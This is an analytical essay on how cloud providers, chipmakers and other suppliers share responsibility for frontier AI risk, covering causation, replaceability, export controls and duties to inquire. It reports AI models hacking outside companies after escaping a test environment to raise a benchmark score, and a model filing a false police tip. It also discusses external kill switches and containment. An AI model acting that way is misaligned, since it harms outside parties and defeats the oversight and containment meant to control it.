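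A bigger problem is that a training run can go badly wrong even if both companies do everything on the list. The lab could keep every hacker out, train a model that is very good at designing viruses, and sell access to it legally. In these documents, security mostly means protecting the customer's systems from outsiders, but the public also needs protection from those systems. The filters on finished AI products provide some of that protection, but a lab doesn't get them when it rents bare machines.

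These documents are useful as security manuals. A bank needs to know that Amazon won't update the machines it rents. The documents mislead only when someone treats them as a full account of a cloud firm's responsibilities. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has published a proposal to extend the shared-responsibility model to ethical lapses, privacy breaches and copyright infringement, which would take account of at least some of the people outside the contract.

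Google thinks the model falls short, even for security. Google Cloud says that most cloud breaches result from customers choosing the wrong settings, and that nobody has clearly defined who does what after an incident. Under an approach it calls "shared fate", it offers safer default settings, ready-made secure designs, and insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. These measures still protect the customer, but Google's reasoning applies more widely. Customers keep failing at a task the contract assigns to them, and Google can make that task easier, so it offers to help.

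### Other ways to divide the duties

The most obvious alternative to assigning responsibility by contract is to assign it by ability to prevent harm. If a child is drowning, the person who can swim should go in, even if someone else left the gate open. By this test, a cloud firm has a few duties that the shared-responsibility model doesn't give it. For instance, it can switch off the machines from outside even if the lab's own controls have stopped working. But it can't make the model less likely to try to escape, so most of the responsibility still falls to the lab.

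Dividing duties by what each firm knows gives a similar result. The lab knows how its model behaved in tests, while the cloud firm knows only that a large run is under way. That is enough to justify asking about the tests, and it is why some researchers want cloud firms to keep records of large runs and help check what labs report.

A third approach holds that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the damage, so that the cost doesn't fall on a victim, such as a hospital, that gained nothing. This seems right for compensation, and labs and cloud firms could pay into a common fund according to what each earns from frontier AI. But profit is a poor guide to who should take precautions, because a landlord may earn a great deal from a data center and have no idea how to stop a rogue program.

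The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. If the cloud provider can prevent an escape for less than the lab can, it should have to pay when one happens, which would give it a reason to take precautions.

This works well when one precaution is enough, but sometimes it is better for both parties to act. Suppose models that escape from one lab cause outsiders an average of $10 million in harm each year. The lab could prevent 60% of the harm by spending $2 million on containment, and the cloud firm could prevent 50% by spending $1 million on network limits that the lab's model can't change.

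| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Lab only | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Cloud only | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Both | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

Looking for the single cheapest party would end in a tie here and miss the best option. The last row assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the same bug defeats both, the cloud's money is wasted, so the cloud has a reason to build and run its own safeguard instead of relying on the lab's software.

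No single test settles everything, but the tests of knowledge and ability both suggest that the lab should do most of the work. Ability and cost suggest that the cloud firm should still handle more than physical security, though its share is fairly modest. It can limit what a cluster can connect to and have a tested way of shutting it down without judging whether the lab deserves to exist, so the worry about arbitrary power is much weaker here than it was with Parler.

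### Nadella's proposal

In a post on X on 10 October 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella suggested another way to divide responsibility. "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it," he wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. The post followed several incidents at the labs, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

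On this view, a company using an AI model should treat it like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. Companies already restrict such employees' access and record what they do. Constantin (2026) explains in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that for AI, this means putting the controls outside the model. If a bank used a model to handle refunds, for example, the model could propose a refund, but a separate program that the model can't alter would check the amount and record the decision, and a member of staff could stop the model halfway through.

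NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists Nadella's seven principles. Besides limits, records and the emergency brake, he wants companies to have a second model or other mechanism check important decisions, to keep testing the whole system, and to have it audited independently of the model. He also wants them to tell the people affected promptly when a system fails. The shared-responsibility model has no equivalent of this last principle, under which the hospital in the earlier example would get a warning.

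To act on this as a seller of AI models, Microsoft would have to build products that let customers set limits the model can't change, keep records it can't edit, and stop it at any moment. It would also have to admit promptly when one of its own systems failed. So far these are only Nadella's views. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that the post announced no product or company policy and left open who would write or enforce the standards. Financial Express' *Insider risks* adds that Nadella was absent from the September White House lunch where other tech leaders signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

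The proposal is also convenient for Microsoft. NDTV Profit reports that Nadella thinks a company that deploys a model remains responsible for managing its access to data and systems, even if a well-known developer supplied it. That is sensible advice for the bank, but customers already have this responsibility under the shared-responsibility model. A supplier that warns buyers not to trust its product must still make it as safe as it can.

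Nadella's principle is harder to apply when Microsoft rents computing power to labs, which the post doesn't seem to have been about. One reading is that the lab has authority over the compute Microsoft supplies, so Microsoft should not interfere. The limits that Microsoft's researchers published on 14 September fit this reading. They prohibit engineering models to escape human control or deceive users, but according to The Straits Times they apply to Microsoft's own development of advanced models, so they wouldn't cover a lab that only rents its machines.

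But Nadella's reasons support the opposite conclusion. He thinks companies shouldn't rely on a model maker's assurances, and a lab testing its own model has only its own assurances to rely on. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were still in testing, so no bank or other customer was in a position to stop them. OpenAI both supplied the intelligence and had authority over it. If Nadella is right that those two jobs should be separate, someone outside the lab needs a way to stop the machines.

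Microsoft could provide an off switch for the clusters it rents out, but it would be a bad choice to decide when to use the switch, because it competes with the labs and might be too slow to stop one that pays it billions. It would be better for Microsoft to maintain the switch and test it regularly, and for a regulator or an independent body to decide when to use it, under rules the lab had seen before signing its contract.

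## Indispensable inputs and distance from the harm

A cloud firm can stop a training run because the computers are in its building. ASML has no such control because its chip-printing machines sit in chip factories far from any lab. Yet nobody could have trained a model like Astra without those machines, so the supplier that matters most to frontier AI may be one of the furthest from it. Criticised suppliers often point to their distance from the user, or argue that the user would have got the same goods elsewhere. To judge either defence, we first need to know what it means for a supplier to cause something its customer does.

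### Causing a training run

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips at a site that Oracle runs, so that run would not have happened without both companies. But OpenAI might have trained a similar model a few months later on other companies' machines. Whether Nvidia and Oracle count as causes under the test therefore depends on whether it is applied to that run or to any run like it.

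The but-for test also gives the wrong answer when a lab has more chips than it needs. Suppose a lab needs 100,000 chips for a run and rents 60,000 from each of three clouds. Any one of the clouds could pull out and the lab would still have 120,000, so by the but-for test none of the three caused the run.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright named the standard repair the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Any two of the clouds, together with the lab's staff, data and electricity, are enough for the run, but that set is no longer sufficient if either cloud is removed. All three clouds are therefore causes. In the case of Astra, ASML, TSMC, the memory makers, Nvidia, Oracle and Crusoe are causes too, and so is whoever supplied the cooling water. The test identifies everyone who took part without ranking them, so it can't settle who is to blame.

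A third test is whether the supplier made the result more likely. Suppose OpenAI had a 70% chance of finishing a model like Astra by September without Oracle and a 95% chance with it. If such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the 25 percentage points Oracle added raised the risk of an accident by about 1 in 4,000. This test suits the danger from labs best, because it allows for degrees of contribution and applies to harms that haven't happened. But nobody knows the real numbers, especially the chance that OpenAI would have finished without Oracle.

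None of these tests measures how hard a supplier is to replace or how close it is to the lab. Huang told Patel that plumbers and electricians are the hardest bottleneck in building data centers. Electricians at Abilene are necessary, scarce and close to the machines, but hardly anyone would blame them for what Astra does.

### Who could be replaced, and how soon

ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It sold 17 of them in the three months to September 2026 for an average of about €240 million each, based on totals in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for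 2030.

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%. These figures cover all contract chips, including simple ones for televisions, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which make its advanced chips, were full.

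Memory looks more competitive. Samsung had 38% of the market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, in the third quarter, followed by SK Hynix with 29%, Micron with 21% and the Chinese company CXMT with 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). In high-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM, the lead is moving from SK Hynix towards Samsung. But competition helps a buyer only if the rival suppliers have memory left to sell. The research firm Counterpoint, quoted in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), attributes the market's growth mainly to higher prices rather than more memory, and says that major new factories won't start up until 2028.

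Frontier AI as a whole could do without Nvidia, since Claude and Gemini were both trained on Google's TPUs, as Patel pointed out. OpenAI would find it harder. Huang said that moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work, and a rival chipmaker would also need memory and factory time, much of which Nvidia has reserved years ahead.

The last column below is a rough judgement, and the second leaves out the assemblers.

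| Supplier | Firms between it and OpenAI | Who could replace it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | TSMC, Nvidia, Oracle | Nobody, for EUV machines | Not for many years |
| TSMC | Nvidia, Oracle | Samsung, in small part | Several years |
| Any one memory maker | Nvidia, Oracle | The other two big ones | Partly now, more from 2028 |
| Nvidia | Oracle | Google, Amazon, AMD | A year or more for a lab built around its chips |
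| Oracle | None | Other clouds | Months, if they have chips to spare |
| Crusoe | Oracle | Other builders | As long as a new site takes |

The hardest firms to replace are mostly at the top of the table, furthest from the lab. Huang is more relaxed about all of them. He told Patel that no supply-chain bottleneck lasts more than two or three years once customers show they want more, though he made an exception for energy. Even if he is right, two or three years is a long time in an industry where labs release new flagship models every few months.

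### Would China have the compute anyway?

The best-known claim that a supplier can be replaced is Huang's statement to Patel that China already has enough compute. He said Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Anthropic has. Huawei uses an older, 7-nanometre manufacturing process, but Huang put such chips on a par with Hopper, the Nvidia generation on which he said labs had largely trained today's models. He argued that if the chips are weaker, China can wire more of them together, because it has abundant energy and empty data centers already connected to power. He also thinks clever algorithms matter more than hardware, and that China has half the world's AI researchers.

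Patel cited estimates that China can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, partly because export controls keep EUV machines out. He put Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half of Nvidia's H200. Huang answered that the Chinese use twice as many chips, but they can do that only if Huawei can make twice as many. The empty data centers weaken his argument, because if China has buildings and power but not enough chips to fill them, it can immediately use any that Nvidia sells. Patel said the heads of Chinese AI companies complain of the same shortage.

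Huang also contradicted himself, as Patel noticed. If Nvidia's chips are so much better that they would beat Huawei's in open competition, China can't be just as well off without them. Huang replied that people take the only option they have. That explains why Chinese labs buy from Huawei, but not why they would get as much done with its chips. Zvi lists the same contradiction and adds that China's capacity to make even much worse chips is severely limited.

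The factory figures mostly support the critics for now. China's three big contract chipmakers had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), which draws on an analysis by a Taiwanese official. This is weak evidence because the figure covers all chips and a shrinking share of a booming market can still mean higher output. In memory chips, China is catching up quickly. CXMT grew by 716% in a year, and an analyst quoted in The Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) thinks it is only a matter of time before the company joins the three big makers.

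Huang has a better argument about the longer run. On 1 December 2026, about a week after Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive, he told Congress in writing that shutting American firms out of China gives Huawei a protected home market from which it can expand abroad. He said America had made this mistake with 5G phone networks, as IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Peter Wennink, who ran ASML for years, made a similar argument against the Dutch limits on selling chipmaking machines, according to Barry.

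Amodei, quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), answers that China will build its own chip industry whatever America does. He expects this to take many years, and says that selling chips gives China "a big boost during that time". Nvidia gave his view some support in August, when it told investors that Beijing had restricted purchases of some H200s that Washington had licensed. A government that stops its own companies from buying better chips is already protecting Huawei's home market, so an American ban would protect Huawei less than Huang suggests, and would also take away fewer chips than Huang's critics hope.

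Barry accepts that China may eventually close the gap, but he thinks this is irrelevant because export controls are meant to buy time. The amount of time they buy can be estimated.

### Working out the difference

The net effect of a refusal is the supply withdrawn, multiplied by the share that nobody else replaces:

**net loss = supply withdrawn × (1 − share replaced)**

The period has to be stated, because the share replaced usually grows as rivals expand.

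Suppose a lab expects to have a million chips next year, 800,000 of them from one supplier, and that supplier refuses to provide them. If other suppliers replace 300,000 of those chips within the year, the lab is still 500,000 short and has half the compute it planned on.

Half sounds crippling, but frontier labs expand very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the lab is left with a fraction *f* of what it would have had, then

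**delay in years = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln *g***

If a lab has half the compute it would otherwise have, and its compute grows fivefold each year, it reaches any given scale about five months later (ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or 0.43 years).

| Share of the 800,000 replaced | Chips lost | Compute left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 20% | 12 months |
| 37.5% | 500,000 | 50% | 5 months |
| 75% | 200,000 | 80% | Under 2 months |
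| All | 0 | 100% | None |

These figures assume that the lab keeps growing at the old rate from its lower starting point, and they leave out improvements in algorithms. If those improvements triple what a lab gets from each chip every year, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and losing half its chips sets it back only three months. But researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so the algorithms might also improve more slowly.

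The same calculation can be done for China, though only roughly, since a country's total compute doesn't determine the size of its largest training run. With a tenth of America's compute, China would be about 17 months behind. Imports that doubled its compute would cut the gap to 12 months. Those five months matter if the purpose of the lead is to repair software before someone attacks it. According to Barry, Anthropic thought other labs would match Mythos within six to 18 months, so five months could be most of the time available. Huang told Patel that America has a hundred times more compute than anywhere else. He may have been speaking loosely, but that ratio would put China almost three years behind, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China already has plenty of compute.

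Huang's argument about 5G implies that the share replaced can exceed 100%, because a ban could help Huawei grow until it sells China more computing power than Nvidia ever would have. Refusing to sell could then reduce China's compute in 2028 but increase it in 2036. Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reported that Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions hadn't slowed China. Supporters of the controls cite testimony to Congress that the controls have slowed China's progress in chips. Someone who cares mainly about the next two or three years should put more weight on the near-term loss, because Huang's case for full replacement is weakest in those years.

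While chips are scarce, refusing one buyer doesn't reduce the world's compute, because another buyer takes the chips. Zvi uses this to argue against exports, since every chip that goes to China is one that America doesn't get. But if Nvidia turned away a careless American lab, the lab's competitors would quickly take its chips. That would help if the danger came from that one lab, but it would do little if the danger came from all the labs racing each other. To slow the whole race, somebody would have to make fewer chips. A boycott by Nvidia alone might not achieve that, because TSMC could in time use the same production lines to make chips for Google and AMD.

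### "Our customers' customers' customer"

Huang defended Nvidia before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 by pointing to its distance from chip smuggling. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

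Distance by itself does not seem to excuse a supplier. Two chip sellers might both know that their chips will end up in a particular weapons laboratory, and both be able to prevent it by cancelling an order. If they differ only in that one sells to the laboratory directly and the other sells through three trading companies, it is hard to see why the second is less to blame. If anything, the trading companies make the second seller's conduct look worse, as disguised shipments did van Anraat's.

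A reseller who dealt directly with his buyer but was fooled by a forgery did little wrong. A seller who had seen the shipping plan did serious wrong, even from four steps away. This suggests that distance usually excuses suppliers only because distant suppliers tend to know less and have less control.

A legal objection to this is that someone else's free and deliberate act often breaks the chain of causation between a person's conduct and the harm, and each extra sale adds another such act. But courts are much less ready to excuse someone who should have expected the later act. Nvidia could foresee that OpenAI would train a large model on its chips, though it might not foresee a smuggler's lie.

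Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed, a direct customer, was diverting chips. Nvidia later got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look inside all the boxes at Megaspeed's data centers. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Still, Nvidia was close enough to ask about the boxes and cut off the supply, so its distance from the final user in China doesn't explain why it acted when it did.

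Huang offered a different excuse in his opening statement. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he said he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics "clearly enough, until recently". This is the right kind of excuse because it concerns what he knew, but it works only if he couldn't reasonably have known more. American export law may be stricter than ordinary morality here because, as The Business Times points out, it treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it.

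Distance from the harm reduces ASML's responsibility more than Nvidia's. ASML's engineers can't see how OpenAI tests a model, and the company can't withhold a machine from one lab, because each machine will print chips for hundreds of companies. Nvidia works so closely with OpenAI that distance barely reduces its responsibility.

### When only one firm can stop it

The duty to rescue a drowning child is greatest when only one person there can swim. An indispensable supplier may be in that person's position, even if it has done nothing wrong.

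A swimmer should save a drowning child even though she had to work to learn to swim. ASML can likewise have extra duties even though it became irreplaceable by solving a problem that its competitors gave up on, which may seem unfair. A better objection than unfairness is that ASML can't restrict AI chips without restricting others. Saving a child harms nobody, whereas refusing to ship EUV machines would eventually mean fewer chips for phones, cars and hospital scanners as well as AI. It would also not stop a model that a lab is training today, since the machines ASML ships now will mostly print chips for later models. Oracle is far easier to replace, yet it could halt one dangerous run within minutes without interrupting anyone else's work.

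In an emergency, then, the duty to act falls mainly on the firm near the lab, even if others could replace it. An indispensable firm is better placed to help with slower decisions, such as how much capacity the world should build and which countries should get it. ASML knows years ahead how many advanced chip factories are coming, while governments would otherwise have to guess. Barry, who faulted Huang for his lack of candour, says each of the home countries of ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix hosts a single point of failure in the supply chain. He wants the three firms to keep governments informed through a formal arrangement, which would cost them far less than refusing to sell.

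The three memory makers are indispensable only as a group. Each can say that the other two would eventually make up the shortfall, just as each of the three clouds could say that the lab had chips to spare. If all three say this, none of them acts, although together they could slow every frontier lab. They can't easily coordinate a refusal, because rivals who agree on whom to refuse risk breaking competition law, so a government would have to make the rule for all three.

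## Whether the AI labs' warnings put suppliers on notice

Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI labs have said publicly that the technology they are building could wipe out humanity. A supplier's customers rarely talk about their own products this way. Suppliers far removed from a harm are usually excused because they know less about it, but every supplier of frontier AI has access to these warnings, and one that has heard them may no longer be able to plead ignorance.

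### Three ways of knowing

Suppose a man lends his car to a drunk friend, who hits a cyclist. If the owner watched the friend finish a bottle of wine, he had actual knowledge that the friend was drunk. If he was looking at his phone and missed the slurred speech, he had constructive knowledge, which means the law treats him as knowing what a reasonable person would have noticed. If he suspected that the friend was drunk and left the keys under the doormat to avoid finding out, he was wilfully blind.

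Wilful blindness is more than carelessness. In 2011 the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court said that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The fryer company had done both, unlike the man with the phone, who did neither.

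Notice is information that obliges someone to find out more. If a friend with slurred speech wants to borrow a car, the owner has to ask whether he has been drinking before handing over the keys, even though the slurring could be from a dental anesthetic.

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. The labs have said publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.
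2. Their suppliers have heard them.
3. A supplier that has heard this from its own customer can't later say that it knew of no danger.
4. So it must at least inquire before it goes on selling.

This asks for questions, not for a refusal to sell.

### What the labs have said

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. So did Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, and two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Marian Croak. TIME noted that the signatories came from the labs and "the big tech companies that pay their bills". CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon had signed at the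 time, and nobody from Nvidia is among the prominent names at the top of the list.

The center wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the risk seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Microsoft and Google executives signed the statement themselves, so for those companies it is more than a warning from a customer. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google promised to halt development of their own models if these became too dangerous, Steve Ranger reported for ITPro.

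The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In January Amodei wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

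A week later, employees of the labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that there was a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, according to The Decoder. They asked the American government to support work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, but they didn't ask for a pause. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, saying that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

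Very few of those who signed worked for companies that are only suppliers. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, several of them at smaller labs. Two days later the total had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

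In September Amodei (2026) went further than the letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them.

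The same month, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by 2030. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system, and OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

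The lab employees addressed their request to the government, and the lawmakers addressed theirs to the labs. But a warning can put people on notice even when it is meant for someone else, just as a man who hears his neighbour shout about a gas leak shouldn't light a cigarette.

### Disbelief is different from ignorance

Jensen Huang has heard the warnings. By March his frustration with "doomers" was one of the subjects of Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). In September he said forecasts of extinction were "not grounded in science" and that scaring people was irresponsible, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Days later he called such fears a "distraction", just as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about them, as Ruberry (2026) notes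 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

Huang's defence is therefore that the warnings are wrong. If he sincerely believes this, he isn't wilfully blind, because he doesn't think the danger is probable. But constructive knowledge depends on what he should have known, so his disbelief also has to be reasonable. A car owner who is convinced that his friend never drinks should still notice that the friend can't stand up.

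*'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes the reasons Huang gave to the podcaster Ezra Klein. Klein had asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%. Huang called the estimate irresponsible and recalled that Hinton had once wrongly advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. That mistake shows that Hinton can be wrong about jobs, but it is a poor reason to ignore him about everything else, and hundreds of other people signed the 2023 statement.

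Huang also accepts more of the warnings than his dismissals suggest. He told Klein that the Hugging Face attack had exposed engineering problems with containment, or keeping agents inside their test environment, and with alignment, by which he meant teaching them what they may not do in pursuit of a goal. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, whereas most labs put 80% into capability. He also said that if the labs had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great.

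So the head of Nvidia thinks that most labs spend too little on checking their products, that one of his main customers failed to contain its agents, and that any lab that can't should close. These views give him good reason to find out whether the labs can contain their models, even if he thinks Hinton's 10% is nonsense.

Suppliers sound less confident in their annual reports to investors, where American companies have to describe the main risks to their business. In its report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia warned that it could face legal liability or damage to its reputation if it enabled AI that had unintended consequences or caused controversy over human rights, privacy or jobs. Microsoft warned in its report for the year to June 2024 that poor AI development practices, whether its own or other companies', could lead to incidents that harm society.

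These passages are weak evidence of what executives believe. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, partly because it is harder to sue a company that gave a warning. The passages also concern losses to shareholders, not global catastrophe. But a company that has told investors it might be blamed for harmful AI can't easily claim later that it never considered the possibility.

CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety, given what Nvidia earns from AI. He said Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products. This is true, but the labs would lose everything in a catastrophe too, and by his own account they still spend too little on checking.

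### Are the warnings good enough?

Some of the warnings are vague. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the July letter as a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", and the 2023 statement gives no date, mechanism or probability. A supplier couldn't use either to decide which order to turn down. This vagueness rules out a duty to refuse orders but not a duty to inquire, because a warning that lacks details is a reason to ask for them. Amodei's forecast about a botnet, however, specifies a mechanism, a cost and a period that ends in September 2027.

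The warnings may also be self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a $30 trillion market. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, several labs that agreed to slow down now face an antitrust lawsuit alleging that their plans are self-serving.

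This is a good reason not to refuse a sale on a lab leader's word. If Nvidia cut off OpenAI because Amodei was worried, Anthropic would be the first to benefit. But suppliers should still ask questions, because a warning can serve the interests of the person giving it and still be worth investigating. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that readings of Amodei's essay range from a marketing ploy to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough, and decides to take it at face value. Karpf himself thinks the race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He objects to the industry policing itself, which is an argument for more questions from outside.

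The labs' disclosures also deserve more trust than their forecasts, because a company that admits its software broke into other companies is inviting lawsuits. Huang himself says the labs could face civil and perhaps criminal liability. People sometimes confess for publicity, but the legal risk makes that motive less likely here.

A more interesting objection is that the labs keep buying chips. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed draft paperwork for a share sale and that xAI, Elon Musk's lab, has raised $20 billion, although the leaders of both labs want to slow down. If they thought their product might kill everyone, surely they would stop making it.

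A lab's chip orders reflect what it thinks would happen if it stopped buying, which may be very different from how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose the head of a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the race between labs ends in catastrophe. She also thinks that if her lab dropped out, less careful rivals would hire her staff and the chance would rise to 11%. She will keep ordering chips. A supplier that concluded from her orders that she wasn't worried would be badly wrong.

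In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic reduces the overall risk by showing other companies how to build AI carefully, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race as well as to be careful, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

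Huang rejects the idea that competition forces the labs to do anything, telling Klein, "These are companies with agency." If he is right, the objection fails even more clearly, because the suppliers' customers are freely choosing to run a risk that they describe as enormous. A large order would do little to reassure a seller of explosives whose customer said that they might well flatten the street but that a competitor was doing the same thing. The labs' purchases cast some doubt on their most extreme claims, which weakens the case for refusing to sell but not the case for asking questions.

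Experts also disagree about the danger, and The Decoder reports that the people who signed the July letter disagree among themselves. A supplier can reasonably side with the optimists, and it would be odd to require Nvidia to shut down its best customers over a question specialists can't settle. Suppliers therefore have no duty to refuse to supply the labs, at least when there is no other evidence to consider.

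Disagreement among experts about a danger is a reason to inquire further. The optimists' view would defeat a supplier's duty to inquire only if the supplier could be almost certain that it was right. Suppose a supplier thinks it 99% likely that there is no danger, and 1% likely that Hinton's estimate of 10% is correct. Its overall estimate is then 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to justify asking questions when the danger is the destruction of society. Huang has sounded less certain than that. Kundu reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know* that Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives.

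### A warning about everyone

The strongest objection is that a warning about the whole industry doesn't single out any sale. Car dealers know that cars kill people, but that doesn't oblige them to investigate each buyer. American courts take a similar view of complicity. Mexico sued American gun makers, accusing them of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the lawsuit, partly because Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the gun makers had helped with.

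This means suppliers have no duty to refuse any particular customer, or to question most customers, such as the student with eight rented chips. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a supplier could easily question all of them, just as a car dealer with five customers could speak to each one after hearing that drivers of exactly their kind were unusually likely to crash.

Some of the warnings are specific. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July named the customer, described what its agents did and explained how the containment had failed. From that day OpenAI's suppliers had notice about a particular lab, just as questions about the boxes at Megaspeed gave Nvidia notice about a particular reseller. Nvidia may know more about the attack than any other supplier because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it now owns Hugging Face.

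The more specific a warning is, the more it requires of a supplier. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

| Warning | What it concerns | What a supplier should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Advanced AI in general | Decide which of its sales could add to the danger |
| July 2026 letter | Automated AI research at the leading labs | Ask each lab how it keeps control of its models |
| Amodei's September essay | Swarms of agents within a year, at any lab | Ask soon, and ask about containment in particular |
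| OpenAI's July disclosure | OpenAI's agents, which had already escaped | Ask OpenAI what failed, what has changed and who has checked |
| An engineer's report that a model is escaping now | One system on known machines | Stop the machines, if it can, while someone checks |

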